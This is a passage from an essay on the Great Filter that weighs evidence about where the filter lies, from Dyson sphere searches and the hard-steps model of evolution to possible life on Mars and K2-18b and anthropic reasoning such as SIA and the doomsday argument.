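Wright and colleagues question this observation too, pointing out that reaching a place is different from settling there permanently. Aircraft have let people cross the Earth in days for decades, yet most spots on the planet show no obvious sign of humans. Nor has anyone looked thoroughly for small alien machines in the solar system, and Hanson himself admits that a small colony among the asteroids could be hard to detect. What we see therefore rules out thorough and permanent occupation, but not visits. If the Galaxy is busy, all the visitors over billions of years would have had to leave the solar system's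 resources alone.

### The Dyson sphere candidates

A Dyson sphere is a swarm of collectors around a single star, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. From outside, it would look like a star with too much infrared light. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years and picked out seven candidates, now labelled A to G. All were M dwarfs, the small red stars that are the most common type. Between 7 and 17 per cent of the light from each seemed to come out as infrared.

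The obvious natural explanation was a disc of dust, but such discs usually surround young stars. In *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) examined the seven stars and three similar ones, H to J. They found ordinary M dwarfs with no clear sign of youth, and could not explain the excess from the starlight alone.

At least for several candidates, the explanation was a galaxy far behind the star. WISE blurs together objects less than about 6 to 12 arcseconds apart, so a dusty galaxy behind a star can add its infrared light to the star's. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) identified a radio source near candidate G as the active core of a distant galaxy. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, then checked the other nine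 candidates in existing images. They found strong evidence of contamination for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, and marginal evidence for E, F, H and J. Only D and I showed no obvious sign of it.

Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed candidates D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope. In each case, a galaxy about one arcsecond from the star produced the excess. A Dyson sphere of the inferred temperature would be less than 0.01 arcseconds across, too small for the telescope to separate from its star. The older images of D had shown no contaminating galaxy, so the lack of evidence against candidate I is only weak support for it.

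In the original search, Suazo and colleagues underestimated the number of these chance alignments because they applied their estimated rate only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer infrared wavelengths. Some of those stars may have been detected only because a galaxy behind them made them look brighter. Applied to all five million stars, the same rate gives about 60 alignments within 3.25 arcseconds. Zackrisson and colleagues warn that this number is also unreliable, because other checks would have removed many of those cases. They think faint dusty galaxies could explain all seven original candidates, although nobody has counted such galaxies at the required faintness.

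Close inspection has not confirmed any candidate Dyson sphere. Some could still exist nearby, because natural sources of infrared make it hard to recognise structures that cover only a small part of a star.

### Civilisations that stay small

Perhaps civilisations could spread but don't. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that intelligent civilisations cannot sustain exponential growth, so none keeps it up long enough to fill the Galaxy.

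Filling the Galaxy doesn't require human growth rates, which can't continue for long. If the number of settled systems grew by 0.001 per cent a year, it would rise from one to 100 billion in about 2.5 million years, and by then the main constraint would be travel. At a hundredth of that rate it would take 250 million years, a small part of the Galaxy's history. For limits on growth to explain the silence, nearly all civilisations would have to stop growing altogether or collapse for good. Hanson's reply about factions and exceptions applies to the first possibility, and the second is a late filter. Civilisations that plan to do most of their computing when the universe is colder don't explain the silence either, unless they also leave the resources they will need untouched and undefended until then.

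### Hidden neighbours

In another family of explanations, advanced civilisations are all around us but stay hidden. They might be watching us as we watch animals in a zoo, or waiting until we are mature enough to join them. Bostrom sees no way to rule this out conclusively, but sets it aside as less plausible than the alternatives.

Unlike the idea that everyone independently prefers to stay at home, the zoo hypothesis doesn't need thousands of civilisations to make the same choice. A single civilisation that controlled the Galaxy could impose restraint on all the others. But it would have to enforce that restraint for a very long time. Hanson notes that owners learn less from each additional reserve, while groups that use their resources gain an advantage over groups that don't. Keeping intruders out of so much empty space would also take a lot of resources. The owners of other galaxies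 would have to follow a similar policy, or use so little energy that our surveys miss them.

Hostile neighbours don't fit the evidence much better. Some authors imagine probes that hunt down young civilisations, which would give others a reason to keep quiet. Hanson asks why such probes would not also colonise the systems they visited, since colonising would give them more probes and deny resources to rivals.

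If the zoo hypothesis were true, we could infer nothing about a filter from the silence. Expanding civilisations would exist, and some of them would have survived whatever lies ahead of us.

### If nobody can travel

The other explanations work only if almost every civilisation makes the same choice, or if one polices the rest. But if physics made travel between the stars impossible, no civilisation could do it, however many there were and whatever they wanted.

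Few people who have considered interstellar travel think it is impossible. Hanson judged in 1998 that slow, self-sufficient ships were almost within reach for anyone rich enough to build them, and he knew of no obvious limit on a spacecraft's speed below the speed of light. Bostrom would call a technology permanently infeasible only if it broke a hard physical constraint. Griffith and colleagues compare interstellar travel with the other great project in Hanson's story, enclosing the Sun. Our solar panels fall short of that by a factor of about 10^17, while our most distant probes fall short of the nearest star by a factor of only a few thousand.

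Crossing the distance is the easy part, though. A probe must still work after a journey of decades or millennia and then build a copy of itself from local rock, and nobody has shown that this can be done reliably enough to continue through 37 generations. I think infeasible travel is an unlikely explanation for the silence, but a more plausible one than every civilisation preferring to stay at home.

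Sandberg, Drexler and Ord offer a way to handle such doubts. If we might overlook each civilisation for a separate reason, we are very unlikely to overlook all of them when there are many. A shared cause, however, would hide them all. If we give such a cause a 10 per cent probability and assume that without it we would certainly have noticed any civilisation in the Galaxy, the silence raises the probability that we are alone in the Galaxy from their 52 per cent to 0.52 ÷ (0.52 + 0.1 × 0.48), or about 92 per cent. With a 50 per cent probability of a shared cause, the result would be 68 per cent.

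### The argument that remains

How much of Hanson's limit survives depends mainly on how far civilisations can travel. These are rough figures for the highest chance per star that the evidence allows:

| Assumption | What the evidence rules out | Limit per star |
|---|---|---|
| Travel between galaxies is feasible at near light speed | Lasting expansion that would have reached us | 10^-22 |
| Travel is feasible only within a galaxy | Civilisations using most of the starlight in any of 100,000 galaxies | 10^-16 |
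| Travel is feasible only within a galaxy | Thorough settlement of our own Galaxy | 10^-11 |
| Travel between stars is infeasible | Very little, given how incomplete the searches are | No useful limit |

The first row would hold even if an expansion moved too fast for us to see it coming. The second row assumes galaxies about as large as ours.

The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that, if civilisations can travel between the stars, lasting expansion that thoroughly changes the places it reaches must be extremely rare. We have no good reason to be surprised by this rarity, and we can't infer from it whether other civilisations never arose, died out, or are living quietly at home.

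## What the history of life says about where the filter lies

If lasting expansion is extremely rare, at least one step towards it must nearly always fail. Life on Earth is the only case in which we can study the steps one by one. But any species that studies its own history has passed every earlier step, so even a step that fails on all but one planet in a trillion would appear in our past as a success. The fact that we passed these steps is therefore poor evidence of how hard they were. Their timing is better evidence, which researchers usually interpret with the hard-steps model that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983.

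### Carter's coincidence

Carter compared the roughly 5 billion years between the Earth's formation and the appearance of humans with the about 10 billion years that the Sun will burn steadily. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, he assumed that evolution and the burning of a star run independently. One could then easily have taken a thousand or a million times longer than the other, so it was odd that they differed only by a factor of two.

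Carter considered three possibilities for the time that evolution typically needs to produce intelligent observers. If it were far shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should have appeared while the Earth was young. If it were about the same, that would be an unexplained coincidence. If it were far longer, most stars would burn out before observers evolved around them, and on the rare planets where observers did evolve, they would probably appear late in their star's life. Carter preferred this third explanation, which implies that creatures like us are very rare.

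He rejected the first possibility because he could think of no particular reason for our arrival to be so delayed. Critics have since proposed that we were delayed because the Earth had too little oxygen for us for most of its history.

### Five locks in one hour

In Carter's model, evolution works by trial and error, and each step has a constant chance per year of happening once the previous step is complete. Hanson illustrates how hard steps behave with five combination locks that you must pick by trial and error in one hour, which stands for the time a planet stays habitable. The locks have from one to five dials, so each is ten times harder than the one before:

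| Dials | Expected time | Average time if all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 | 100 hours | 14 minutes |

You would open all five locks in time in only about one attempt in 10,000. In those successes, the last two locks take the same average time, although one is ten times harder than the other, and an average of 14 minutes is left at the end.

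To see why, take the five-dial lock alone. It has about a 1 in 600 chance of opening in the first ten minutes and almost exactly the same chance in the last ten. If we learn only that it opened within the hour, every moment is about equally likely, and the average opening time is half an hour. A six-dial lock would be a tenth as likely to open within the hour, but its opening times would be spread in the same way.

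The same reasoning works for several hard steps in a row. Suppose that step i has a chance f_i per year of happening, and that n steps must fit into a window of W years. The probability density for the steps taking t_1, t_2, … t_n years is

f_1e^(−f_1t_1) × f_2e^(−f_2t_2) × … × f_ne^(−f_nt_n) ≈ f_1 × f_2 × … × f_n

The approximation holds when every step is so hard that f_iW is small, because each exponential is then close to one. The right-hand side doesn't contain the durations, so every way of dividing the window among the n steps and the time left over is equally likely. Each of these n + 1 parts therefore has the same average length, W/(n + 1). The difficulty of the steps affects only how likely the whole sequence is to succeed.

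### Earth's timetable

The time left over has the same average length as a hard step, so how long Earth will remain habitable is evidence about how many hard steps lie in its past. Carter at first assumed that life could last as long as the Sun burns steadily, about 5 billion more years, and inferred only one or two hard steps. Later models estimate that complex life has about a billion years left, because the brightening Sun will overheat the planet and disrupt the carbon cycle that plants depend on.

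*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) uses a window of 5.2 billion years, from 4.2 billion years ago to a billion years from now. Setting 5.2/(n + 1) equal to the one billion years remaining gives about four hard steps, also Watson's best guess (2008). Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) argues for five or six.

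These estimates are loose. With nine hard steps in that window, a billion years or more would still be left over about 15 per cent of the time, while with only one, a billion years or less would be left over about 19 per cent of the time. In 1998, Hanson used his figure of about 0.3 billion years per hard step to predict that only about that much time remained. Current estimates are several times longer.

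The spacing of the past steps is another test of the model. In their reassessment, Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright list the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, eukaryotic cells (complex cells with a nucleus), multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.87 billion the model predicts for five hard steps in a window of 5.2 billion years.

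Earth's gaps are more regular than the model predicts, although advocates count this regularity in its favour. In the model, hard steps take equal times on average over many successful planets, but the gaps on any one planet should vary widely, with a standard deviation that Hanson puts at 76 per cent of the average or more. Earth's gaps have a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion years, or about 25 to 50 per cent of the average, and the longest is at most about three times the shortest. Five random gaps would be that similar only about 4 per cent of the time. Because the dates are uncertain and researchers may have chosen the candidate steps partly for their spacing, the mismatch doesn't refute the model, but the even spacing is also weak evidence that the steps were hard.

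### Two signs of a hard step

In the model, all hard steps take about the same time, so their durations don't show which was hardest. Bostrom therefore looks for candidate steps that happened only once in the history of life and took a long time to happen after their prerequisites were in place. Eyes, limbs and flight fail the first test because each evolved several times. The change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* does poorly on the second because it was quick by geological standards.

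The eukaryotic cell passes both tests. As far as we know, it arose once, some 1.8 billion years after simpler cells, and all plants, animals and fungi descend from it. There are also reasons to think its origin was difficult. It seems to have begun when one simple cell took in another, which became the mitochondrion, the part that supplies the cell's energy. But the machinery cells now use to engulf things exists only in eukaryotes, so it is unclear how the first merger happened. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that DNA from engulfed cells that died would have damaged the host's genes, so the host had to evolve defences, including the nucleus, before its tiny population died out.

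The origin of life also qualifies, though less clearly, since it may have happened quickly. Multicellular life does badly on Bostrom's first test, because biologists think it arose independently more than 40 times, though he counts it as another strong candidate. Only animal multicellularity seems to be unique. Animal cells can swallow other cells, which the walled cells of plants and fungi cannot do.

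If two steps are both hard, the fact that one took longer isn't evidence that it was harder. The eukaryotic cell may have taken several times as long to evolve as life took to begin, yet the origin of life could still be a billion times less likely.

### How long the steps might take

Earlier researchers assumed that the steps were hard and asked how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead fixed the number of steps and used the dates to estimate how long each step should be expected to take. In their four-step calculation, life arose 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotic cells 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago, and intelligence around the present.

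For each expected waiting time, they used the kind of log-uniform prior that Verendel and Häggström tried, ranging from a few minutes, about the fastest that bacteria can divide, to 10^19 years. They then weighted each combination of waiting times by how probable it made the actual dates, given that all the steps happened before the Earth became uninhabitable. This condition corrects for the fact that nobody exists to observe a planet where the steps take too long.

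The time a step took can be strong evidence that the step wasn't easy, but it barely distinguishes a hard step from a far harder one. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a single step took two billion years and had four billion available. Given that the step happened within that time, the delay would be about 1,100 times less likely if the expected waiting time were 200 million years than if it were extremely long. But expected times of ten billion and ten trillion years fit the delay equally well, to within one per cent, because in both cases successes would be spread almost evenly over the four billion years.

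The four-step calculation gives these probabilities:

| Chance of completing all four steps in time | Probability before using the dates | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| Above 1 in 10^12 | 39% | 1.4% |
| Above 1 in 10^24 | 71% | 11% |

After using the dates, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give an 89 per cent probability that intelligent life is so unlikely to arise that we would expect no other in the observable universe. They conclude that the expected waiting times for the steps probably exceed the Earth's habitable lifetime, perhaps by many powers of ten, but they don't give a single best estimate for each step.

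The dates support the first part of this conclusion much better than the second. We can't tell from the record whether steps were slow or astronomically slow, so the extreme figures depend on how much weight the prior gives to very long waiting times. The longest permitted waiting time would have to fall from 10^19 years to about 16 billion to give even a 10 per cent probability that intelligence had a better than one in ten chance of arising. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a limit unreasonable, because some transitions may have required one precise combination out of a vast number. As an example of such numbers, they mention that a protein chain of 300 units has more than 10^285 possible shapes. That is a good reason not to rule out enormous waiting times, but it isn't evidence that evolution ever had to search blindly through so many possibilities.

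The model is testable, though. Small red stars last about a trillion years, so if their planets were as suitable for life as the Earth, hard steps would succeed there at least 10,000 times more often than here. We would then expect to find ourselves orbiting one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that planets of red stars are hostile to complex life. Discovering that any of the four steps happened twice would also be strong evidence that the step is not extremely hard.

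The assumption that completed steps are permanent also matters. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall drop it in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* by adding disasters that can undo a step. A lineage that could easily lose its progress has to take the next step quickly or start again, so the lineages that succeed may have taken hard steps in a short time. In that case, a short gap would not show that a step was easy.

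### Did oxygen set the timetable?

Mills and colleagues (2025) challenge both signs cited as evidence for hard steps. They argue that a step may look unique for reasons other than improbability, and that the environment may have caused the delays.

A step may have happened several times and left only one surviving line. The ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic organelles by taking in bacteria more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar between 90 and 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them.

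Once life has taken a step, it may also prevent that step from happening again. After cyanobacteria began using sunlight to produce oxygen, they could have outcompeted any other microbe just beginning to do the same. Their oxygen destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun, so life could not easily start again, even if it had started easily the first time.

Oxygen is also Mills and colleagues' main explanation for the delays. The atmosphere had almost none until between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago. Eukaryotic cells could not have arisen much before then, though they probably needed at most 0.4 per cent of today's level. People need more than half of today's level to live permanently in a place, and fire in the open air needs about 88 per cent. Oxygen has reliably been that plentiful for only about 400 million years, so humans could have lived on Earth for only about the last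 9 per cent of its history. If that is why we arrived late, hard steps are no longer needed to explain Carter's coincidence.

This explanation works well for humans but less well for the earlier steps. The eukaryotic cell seems to have appeared several hundred million years after there was enough oxygen for it. Nobody knows how much oxygen the first animals needed, and on some estimates the air contained enough for them hundreds of millions of years before they appeared. Rising oxygen also can't explain the timing of life's origin or of the photosynthesis that produced the oxygen, so Mills and colleagues suggest other changes, such as cooling seas. They claim to have found a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

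Oxygen could also have delayed a step that was hard anyway. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of their model in which the last two steps were impossible until oxygen was high and vertebrates lived on land. This made shorter waiting times, and so easier steps, more probable. But there was still a more than 60 per cent probability that the waiting times were long enough to give intelligence less than a 1 in 10^12 chance of evolving.

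Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He grants that each step might have waited for the right conditions, but objects that this would make it a coincidence that the gaps between steps are similar in length to each other and to the time Earth will remain habitable. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Earth's gaps are more even than random steps should produce. His better objection is that if every biological step leading to humans was easy, something else must explain why we see no other civilizations.

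The filter could still lie in two main places. One is the planet's starting conditions, such as its size, composition and distance from its star, which are either suitable or not from the outset. Mills and colleagues allow that oxygen might accumulate too slowly or never on other worlds. That would still be an early filter, but a geological one. The other place is between our stage and expansion. Mills and colleagues expect signs of technology to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, if neither the biological nor the geological steps were hard. Hanson points out that nearly all of those civilisations would then have failed to expand, and that the paper doesn't discuss this.

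### How soon life began

Earth's oceans formed between 4.4 and 4.2 billion years ago, and the oldest confirmed fossils are about 3.5 billion years old. Chemical traces suggest that life is older. The earliest trace is carbon inside a 4.1-billion-year-old crystal. The carbon's mix of isotopes resembles that of living things, although geologists dispute whether life produced it. In 2024, Edmund Moody and colleagues compared the genes of living organisms and estimated that the last common ancestor of all present life lived about 4.2 billion years ago. Life must have begun before that ancestor, so if the estimate is right, life may have appeared less than 200 million years after the first oceans formed.

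Wilman and colleagues suggest that the filter is unlikely to lie at the origin of life, because life started so quickly on Earth. Lineweaver and Tamara Davis made a similar argument in 2002. In *A Lonely Universe*, published in Inference, Lineweaver restates the principle that the faster life appeared on Earth, the more probable it is elsewhere.

Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, explains why this inference is weaker than it seems. Planets where life starts late seldom have time for the remaining hard steps, so observers will tend to find that life on their own planet started early. If there were five hard steps in a window of 5.2 billion years, then among planets that complete all five, about 18 per cent would complete the first within 200 million years. A start that early is therefore only modest evidence that life begins easily. For a start within 5 million years, the figure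 would be half a per cent, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues agree that such an early start would be enough to show that the origin of life isn't extremely rare.

Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on Intelligent Life in the Universe* (2020) reports a calculation by Kipping that favoured life being common but did not settle how common intelligence is. In 2025, Kipping repeated the calculation with life dated to 4.2 billion years ago and put the odds at 13 to 1 or better that life emerges quickly on planets like the early Earth. His model has only one further step, from life to intelligence. If there were several hard steps instead, life would have less time to begin on any planet where intelligence evolved, so its early start on Earth would be less surprising and the odds would be lower.

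Learning that life starts easily would remove much of the uncertainty behind Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's argument that an empty sky should not surprise us. Intelligence could still be rare, because the later steps could be hard.

### Why life on Mars would be bad news

Bostrom hopes that space probes will find Mars completely sterile. He argues that if life had arisen independently on two planets in one solar system, it must have arisen millions of times in the Galaxy. The origin of life could not then be the Great Filter, and the filter would be more likely to lie ahead of us.

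Suppose we initially give a 50 per cent probability to a filter at the origin of life, 30 per cent to a filter among later past steps, and 20 per cent to a filter in our future. Discovering that life arose independently on Mars would rule out the first possibility. If the discovery is equally likely under the other two, they would keep their ratio of three to two, so their probabilities would rise to 60 and 40 per cent. The discovery would be bad news because it would double the probability we give to a future filter, though it would not increase the danger itself.

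More complex life would be worse news because it would also remove later steps from the list. If fossils of a Martian vertebrate that evolved independently reduced the 30 per cent to 5, the probability of a late filter would be 20 out of 25, or 80 per cent. Bostrom says that such a discovery would be by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper's front page.

The calculation assumes that the difficulty of past steps is independent of the difficulty of future ones. Verendel and Häggström showed that the conclusion can reverse if civilisations expand easily in universes where life begins easily. The calculation also treats the filter as a single barrier. If the filter is spread over several steps, ruling one out means the others must together be harder than we thought, but only part of that extra difficulty need lie ahead.

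### Neighbours or relatives

Hanson notes that finding life on Mars would tell us little if life had begun on either Mars or Earth and spread to the other. Impacts can knock rocks from one planet to another, and microbes might survive the journey. To tell us much more, the Martian organisms would have to differ from ours enough to show that they had a separate origin.

We can put this into the example with some invented figures. Suppose that if life begins easily, there is a 50 per cent chance of finding that Mars once had life. If the origin of life is the filter, there is only a 10 per cent chance, through a transfer between the planets. The probabilities after each discovery would be:

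| Discovery | Filter at life's origin | Filter among later past steps | Filter in our future |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Independent life on Mars | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Martian life of unknown ancestry | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| No life on Mars, ever | 64% | 21% | 14% |

A sterile Mars would be good news, but it would improve our outlook less than finding independent life there would worsen it, because Mars might well have stayed lifeless even if life begins easily elsewhere.

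Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that any life on Mars would be very old and share an ancestor with ours. Mars may have been habitable about 100 million years before the Earth had oceans, and an earlier start leaves more time for a series of hard steps. In their model, however, moving the earliest possible start back from 3.8 to 4.4 billion years ago makes our history only about two to seven times more likely.

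Hanson also considers the possibility that life began before the solar system existed and drifted here through interstellar space. The earliest steps could then have had perhaps ten billion years to happen, which might help explain why even the oldest cells were so complex. However, a single origin could have seeded many planets, so life could be common even if it rarely began. Later steps would then have to account for more of the filter.

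### Beyond microbes

Hanson uses the same logic in *Seeing ANYTHING Other Than Huge-Civ Is Bad News* to argue that finding even advanced aliens would be a bad sign. He adds that alien visitors might themselves be part of the filter, since they would probably have come to stop us from expanding. He also considers finding more empty space bad news, because it means the total filter is larger.

A larger total filter could lie entirely in the past and make other civilisations rarer without making our future worse. An empty sky is therefore bad news only if we think some of the additional difficulty may lie ahead.

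In Hanson's view, only two things would be good news about the future filter. We might see a huge civilisation, or detailed engineering and social studies might show that we are close to an irreversible expansion.

### The claims of 2025

Hanson discussed a 1996 report of fossil microbes in a Martian meteorite, but most scientists have since rejected it.

In September 2025, NASA announced that its rover Perseverance had found a potential sign of life in a rock called Cheyava Falls, in an ancient river valley. The rock contains organic carbon and small spots with dark rims, rich in iron minerals that microbes on Earth can produce. Chemical reactions without life can produce the same minerals, and scientists can't determine which process made these from the rover's instruments alone. The rover drilled a sample, which is still on Mars. Even if microbes made the spots, we could not tell from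 the minerals whether those microbes were related to us, so the finding would correspond at most to the third row of the table.

The exoplanet claim concerns K2-18b, a planet larger than the Earth that orbits a red star about 124 light-years away. In April 2025, a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan at the University of Cambridge reported signs of dimethyl sulphide or a related gas in its atmosphere. On Earth, these gases come from living things, mostly marine microbes. The team put the probability of such a signal arising by chance at 0.3 per cent, which is well above the level usually required for a discovery. Other astronomers reanalysed the data and found no statistically significant evidence of either gas. Dimethyl sulphide can also form without life, and researchers have found it in a comet.

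A confirmed detection that far away would be worse news than microbes on Mars, because a shared origin with life on Earth would be much less likely. A survey of many planets would reveal more about the filter than a single detection. Mills and colleagues propose comparing the atmospheres of Earth-like planets of different ages. If the origin of life is hard, hardly any will show signs of life. If life is easy but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard, many will resemble the early Earth and very few will have much oxygen. If Mills and colleagues are right that none of the steps was hard, oxygen will be common on the older planets, which would leave much less room for an early filter.

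## How reasoning from our own existence shifts the filter

Whether intelligent life evolves on a large share of suitable planets or on only one in a million billion, every civilisation will find that it evolved on its home planet. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect. Our existence alone is therefore no evidence that intelligent life evolves easily.

This reasoning assumes that there are enough planets for somebody to exist in both cases. There probably are, since even if only one planet in a million billion produced a civilisation, 10^22 planets would still produce about ten million. But there would be far more civilisations if life arose easily, and philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence for the more crowded universe.

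### Two rules for counting observers

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that one should reason as if one were randomly selected from all actual observers in some reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that one's existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. Supporters of SIA usually combine it with SSA.

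Suppose a scientist tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands tails and two if it lands heads. You know this setup and that the scientist created you. Under SIA, heads is twice as likely as tails, because it produces twice as many people who could be you. Under SSA alone, with the scientist's creations as the reference class, heads and tails remain equally likely, since everyone in the class would have your evidence either way.

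We can apply the rules to the filter by comparing two worlds. In world E, the filter is early, so only one civilisation reaches our stage, and it goes on to expand. In world L, the filter is late, so a thousand civilisations reach our stage, and at most one of them expands, too far away for the others to see. We know that our civilisation is at this stage and sees no others, and we initially consider the two worlds equally likely.

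World L has a thousand times as many observers in our position, so SIA favours it by a thousand to one. The result under SSA depends on the reference class. If the class contains only civilisations at our stage, everyone in it is in our position in both worlds, and the odds stay even.

The result changes if the class includes the descendants of expanding civilisations. Suppose an expanding civilisation has a million descendants for every one of its people who lived at our stage. Then only about one observer in a million in world E lives at our stage. In world L, about one in a thousand does if one civilisation expands, and all of them do if none expands. Our early position is therefore much less surprising in world L. This reasoning is the doomsday argument applied to civilisations.

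| Rule | Odds of L against E | Probability of a late filter |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, only civilisations at our stage | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| SSA with descendants, one civilisation in L expands | 999 to 1 | 99.9% |
| SSA with descendants, none in L expands | about a million to 1 | 99.9999% |
| SIA | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

We are certain to expand in world E and have at most a one in a thousand chance of expanding in world L. Our overall chance is about 50 per cent if the two worlds are equally likely, but at most 0.2 per cent with the odds that SIA gives.

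### Grace's three worlds

Katja Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, developed this reasoning into what people now call the SIA doomsday argument. She explained it with three small worlds, each with three planets and three stages of life. We are at the middle stage. One planet reaches the last stage in every world, and the worlds differ only in where the other two planets fail:

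| Where the filter lies | Planets reaching stage 1 | Planets reaching stage 2 (ours) | Planets reaching stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between stages 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between stages 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Grace treats the three worlds as equally likely and assumes that every planet has the same population at every stage. She then multiplies each world's probability by its total population, as SIA requires, which gives a ratio of 3:5:7. We are at the middle stage, where one third, one fifth and three sevenths of the observers in the three worlds live, so she multiplies by these fractions and the ratio becomes 1:1:3. The probability of a late filter therefore rises from one third to 60 per cent. With a realistic number of planets, an enormous number would replace the 3.

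Under SSA with all three stages in the reference class, we don't multiply by population, so the probability of a late filter rises only to about 45 per cent. It stays at one third if the class includes only the middle stage.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) by itself favours an easy past. It suggests a hard future only when combined with Hanson's trade-off, in which an easier past leaves more of the filter ahead.

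Grace concludes that human extinction is more likely than we would otherwise think, whichever of the main rules is correct. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, she explains that SSA favours larger future filters only between stages that the reference class at least partly covers. If the class also includes earlier creatures, SSA favours smaller past filters too. The rules therefore agree less fully than the title suggests, because SSA produces no shift if the class stops at our own stage.

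### Why SIA cancels only one doomsday argument

SIA leads to a doomsday argument of its own, although it is best known for refuting the ordinary one. Radford Neal (2006) gives an example of the ordinary argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. Suppose either 10^11 or 10^14 humans will ever live, with equal probability, and you are roughly the 60 billionth. Under SSA, your birth rank is a thousand times less likely in the larger future, so the odds against that future become a thousand to one. SIA multiplies the odds in favor of the larger future by a thousand, because it contains a thousand times as many people, so the two futures are equally likely again.

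Grace's *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* discusses why the filter version survives. SIA combined with SSA requires multiplying a world's total population by the share of it at our stage, which gives the number of observers at our stage. A long future doesn't change that number, but an easy past makes it much larger.

Hanson had adopted SIA partly because it blocks the ordinary doomsday argument. In *Very Bad News*, he responded to Grace by drastically raising his estimate of existential risk, and said he was now far more eager to improve refuges. He added in *Beware future filters* that if even a tenth of the filter, measured in powers of ten, lies ahead of us, we have less than a one per cent chance of starting a visible expansion. A tenth of 22 powers of ten is 2.2, or a chance of about 0.6 per cent.

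### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong first accepted Grace's argument, then changed his mind. In *SIA won't doom you*, he objects that the result depends on which worlds we consider. He imagines two worlds with early filters and two with late ones, where one world in each pair has twice as many civilisations at our stage as the other. If all four start out equally likely, SIA makes the more populated world in each pair more likely, but the probability of a late filter remains 50 per cent. With another set of starting probabilities, it falls from 90 to 88 per cent.

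Grace replied that, among worlds of any given size, SIA still favours a late filter. This is a good reply. One can cancel the effect by assuming that worlds with early filters are larger, but there is no obvious reason why larger universes should have earlier filters.

Armstrong also objects that, because we know how old the Galaxy is, SIA should count only civilisations that reach our stage at about the same time as we do. SIA would favour a world with no filter at all, where life everywhere takes several billion years to get going and then never fails, so that the Galaxy has just filled with civilisations like ours. However, civilisations across the Galaxy would have to arrive almost together, since even a few million years' head start would be enough to colonise much of it. Armstrong himself expected a full analysis to show that SIA still slightly increases the chance of doom.

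### The presumptuous philosopher

The standard objection to SIA comes from Bostrom. Suppose two theories of the universe fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one implies that there are ten trillion intelligent species and the other only ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes that the first theory is a trillion times as likely. Hardly any experiment could change the philosopher's mind, because the chance of fraud or error is always greater than one in a trillion. It seems absurd to be this certain before making any astronomical observations.

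Neal replies that it matters why the theories differ on the number of species. They might assume the same size of universe but differ on how densely intelligent life fills it. His example is a 1983 theory that earthlike planets can form only in a narrow region of the Galaxy. If that region contains a fraction f of the places where they could otherwise form, a believer in SIA would multiply the theory's odds by f, because it implies fewer observers.

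To test whether that is reasonable, Neal imagines a few intelligent beings made of plasma living in every star. There are equally many of them on either theory. Those in the Sun don't know where in the Galaxy they are, and they discover people on one of their planets. If such planets can form only in a small region, this discovery is less likely by the factor f. The plasma beings therefore reduce the odds of that theory by exactly as much as SIA would, although they are using ordinary evidence about others.

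The same test supports SIA in the comparison of worlds E and L. A plasma being in a randomly chosen star would be a thousand times as likely to find a civilisation like ours nearby in world L as in world E. Once it had found us, it would favour world L by a thousand to one. If we kept the odds even, we would disagree with it despite having the same information about the universe.

Defenders of SSA can restore agreement by including both humans and plasma beings in the reference class. But the plasma beings must then favour the narrow-region theory before they observe any planets, only because plasma beings would make up a larger share of all observers if it were true. This is doomsday reasoning again, and Neal considers it just as presumptuous.

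He finds no clear answer when the theories imply universes of different sizes, partly because we have no good basis for assigning them prior probabilities. The filter argument mainly concerns how many civilisations arise in a universe of a given size, so it needs only the more defensible version of SIA.

### Who belongs in the reference class?

SSA has a different weakness. In the doomsday argument, we have to decide whether to count only *Homo sapiens*, all apes, or future people with computers in their brains. Neal thinks it is ridiculous for such a decision to affect our estimate of whether anyone will colonise the Galaxy.

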